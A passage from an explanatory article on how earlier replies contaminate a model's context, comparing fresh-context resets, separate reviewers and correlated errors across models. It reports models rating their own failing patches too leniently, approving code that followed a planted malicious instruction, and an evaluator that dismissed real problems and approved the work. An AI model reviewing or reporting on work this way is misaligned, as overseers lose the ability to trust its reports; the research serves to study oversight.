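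The filtering call must itself read the contaminated text. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) tests whether this matters. In its method, AC3, a separate call restates the task from the user's messages alone, then compares the model's earlier replies with that restatement. In the Reset version, the program replaces the conversation with the restatement, a note of the work the call judged correct, and the user's latest message.

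Much of the evidence comes from conversations in which users reveal a task bit by bit. When the call that restated the task could also see the model's replies, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in maths and from 53% to 11% in coding. Without any intervention, it was 60% in maths and 16% in coding. The researchers call the pollution "contagious", and telling the call to use only the user's requirements did not close the gap. These results come from single runs on small sets of hard problems, using a version that added the call's analysis to the conversation without removing anything.

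In a larger test on all 107 database problems, a reset raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, while faithful summaries of the conversation gave between 47.7% and 53.3%. None of 340 such summaries identified an error by the model, so a summariser that only preserves content evidently keeps the model's mistakes too.

The researchers also tested 111 passages from the model's own replies by regenerating the final answer with and without each one. On average, removing a passage raised accuracy by only two percentage points. Sixteen passages changed it by 25 points or more, compared with about nine expected by chance. A few passages therefore seem to cause most of the harm, but AC3 can't identify them. Of the 66 passages that the researchers could track, Reset kept five, none of them useful. Reset works by discarding nearly everything the model wrote and rebuilding the task from the user's side of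 the conversation.

In the meeting example, this would remove the promise of an agenda on Wednesday. But the user wrote both days, so the call that restates the task would still have to read "Thursday" and leave it out. How much AC3 helps in ordinary chats is also less clear. GPT-5-mini as a judge preferred AC3's replies to those written with the full history, but in one check three other judges preferred the replies produced by simply omitting the model's earlier ones.

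### Reviewers that see only the result

Fresh contexts are also useful for checking work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as judges of code and other actions. Sometimes the user presented the work in a new context, and sometimes the model rated it just after producing it, in the same turn or the next.

In the main coding test, a model rating patches in a new context scored the working patch above the failing one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in the next turn and 89% when it did so in the same turn, mostly because it rated failing patches too highly. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

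Telling a model in a new context that the patch was its own typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten, so knowing who wrote the code was not the main cause. In the coding test, the leniency also largely disappeared when another model's patch replaced the judge's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related weakness: most of the models it tested corrected errors from outside but missed the same errors in their own output. Starting the next sentence with "But" or "However" helped, so the models had the ability to correct these errors but did not use it.

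The advantage is smaller in Song's experiment. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right:

| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, only the finished work | 28.6% |
| New session, the work and the original request | 23.8% |
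| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Reviews in a new session did clearly better than second reviews in the original session, but their lead over first reviews there could be due to chance. Song had to exclude one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The lead would have been statistically significant with that run included. It may have been so small because the errors were planted rather than the model's own. Khullar and colleagues found much less leniency towards code from elsewhere.

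Companies that build agents favour separate reviewers. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends that users who want an unbiased evaluation use a helper that has not seen the discussion. According to Yan, Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. Yan gives no figures to support the claim about shared context, and Cognition sells both agents.

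A separate reviewer can still be too lenient. An engineer at Anthropic describes a separate Claude evaluator that found real problems in an app, then decided they didn't matter and approved the work. Several rounds of prompt changes made the evaluator usable, and this was much easier than getting the agent that wrote the app to criticize its own work.

### Errors that calls have in common

A reviewer with an empty context can't be influenced by "Thursday", but it has the same weights as the call it is checking. If a user writes "next Monday" on a Saturday, one call may misread it as the Monday two days away, and a second may well do the same without having seen the first answer. A reset can't remove such an error, because the earlier text didn't cause it.

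Shared weaknesses make repeated checks less valuable. If each of two reviews misses an error with probability $p$, and the misses have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both miss it is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p=0.2$, two independent reviews would both miss 4% of errors. Suppose instead that the model always misses a tenth of the errors and misses each of the others about 11% of the time. Each review still misses 20% overall, but 11% of errors are missed by both, which corresponds to $\rho=0.44$. Even a hundred reviews would not catch the tenth that the model always misses.

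Song (2026) ran a version of this test with the same planted errors in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in separate new sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so it isn't clear whether the gain came from using two different models or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

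Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

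Agreement between calls is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if answers consistently share an error, comparing them reveals no contradiction. For the meeting, checking the calendar would be more reliable than getting a second answer from the same model.

### What a reset costs

Starting a new conversation removes the user's correction along with the mistake. Suppose the calendar still shows the meeting on Thursday because nobody has updated it. In the old conversation, the model could compare that entry with the user's correction. Unless the new conversation also includes the correction, nothing in it will indicate that the calendar is wrong.

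Removing earlier text can also remove work the model still needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tests a customer-service agent that solves phone problems by running diagnostic checks. With the full history, three models solved between 68% and 79% of the tasks. When the program dropped the agent's own messages, which held the results of the checks, the models solved none and repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. With a limited version of Reset that also recorded what the checks had found, the models solved 58–72%, which was no improvement on the full history.

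Long coding projects usually deal with this through a handoff file, where one agent records the state of the work and the next steps for another that starts fresh. Anthropic's engineer relied on such resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as the context filled. The resets fixed this where compaction had not, but they used more tokens, took longer and made the program more complicated. With Claude Opus 4.5 the problem largely disappeared, and the engineer went back to one continuous session with compaction. A handoff file influences the next agent as any other message would, so if it contains "agenda for Thursday", that agent starts with the old mistake.

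The effort a reset takes depends mainly on how much the new context has to contain. For the meeting, it is one sentence. After two days of debugging, the useful part of the history may include hundreds of test results and failed attempts that nobody could list from memory. Starting again can still be worthwhile if a mistake has spread through many replies, because finding every trace may take longer than restating the task. Resets also work well for reviews, where the reviewer needs the finished work but not the discussion that led to it.

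The new opening should come from the original sources where possible, such as the latest invitation or the user's own requirements. Generating it in the old conversation is quicker, but then a model call with "Thursday" in its context chooses what to carry over. The opening must also include any rule that still applies, such as the user's instruction "don't act until I tell you to", because an agent that starts fresh won't otherwise have it.
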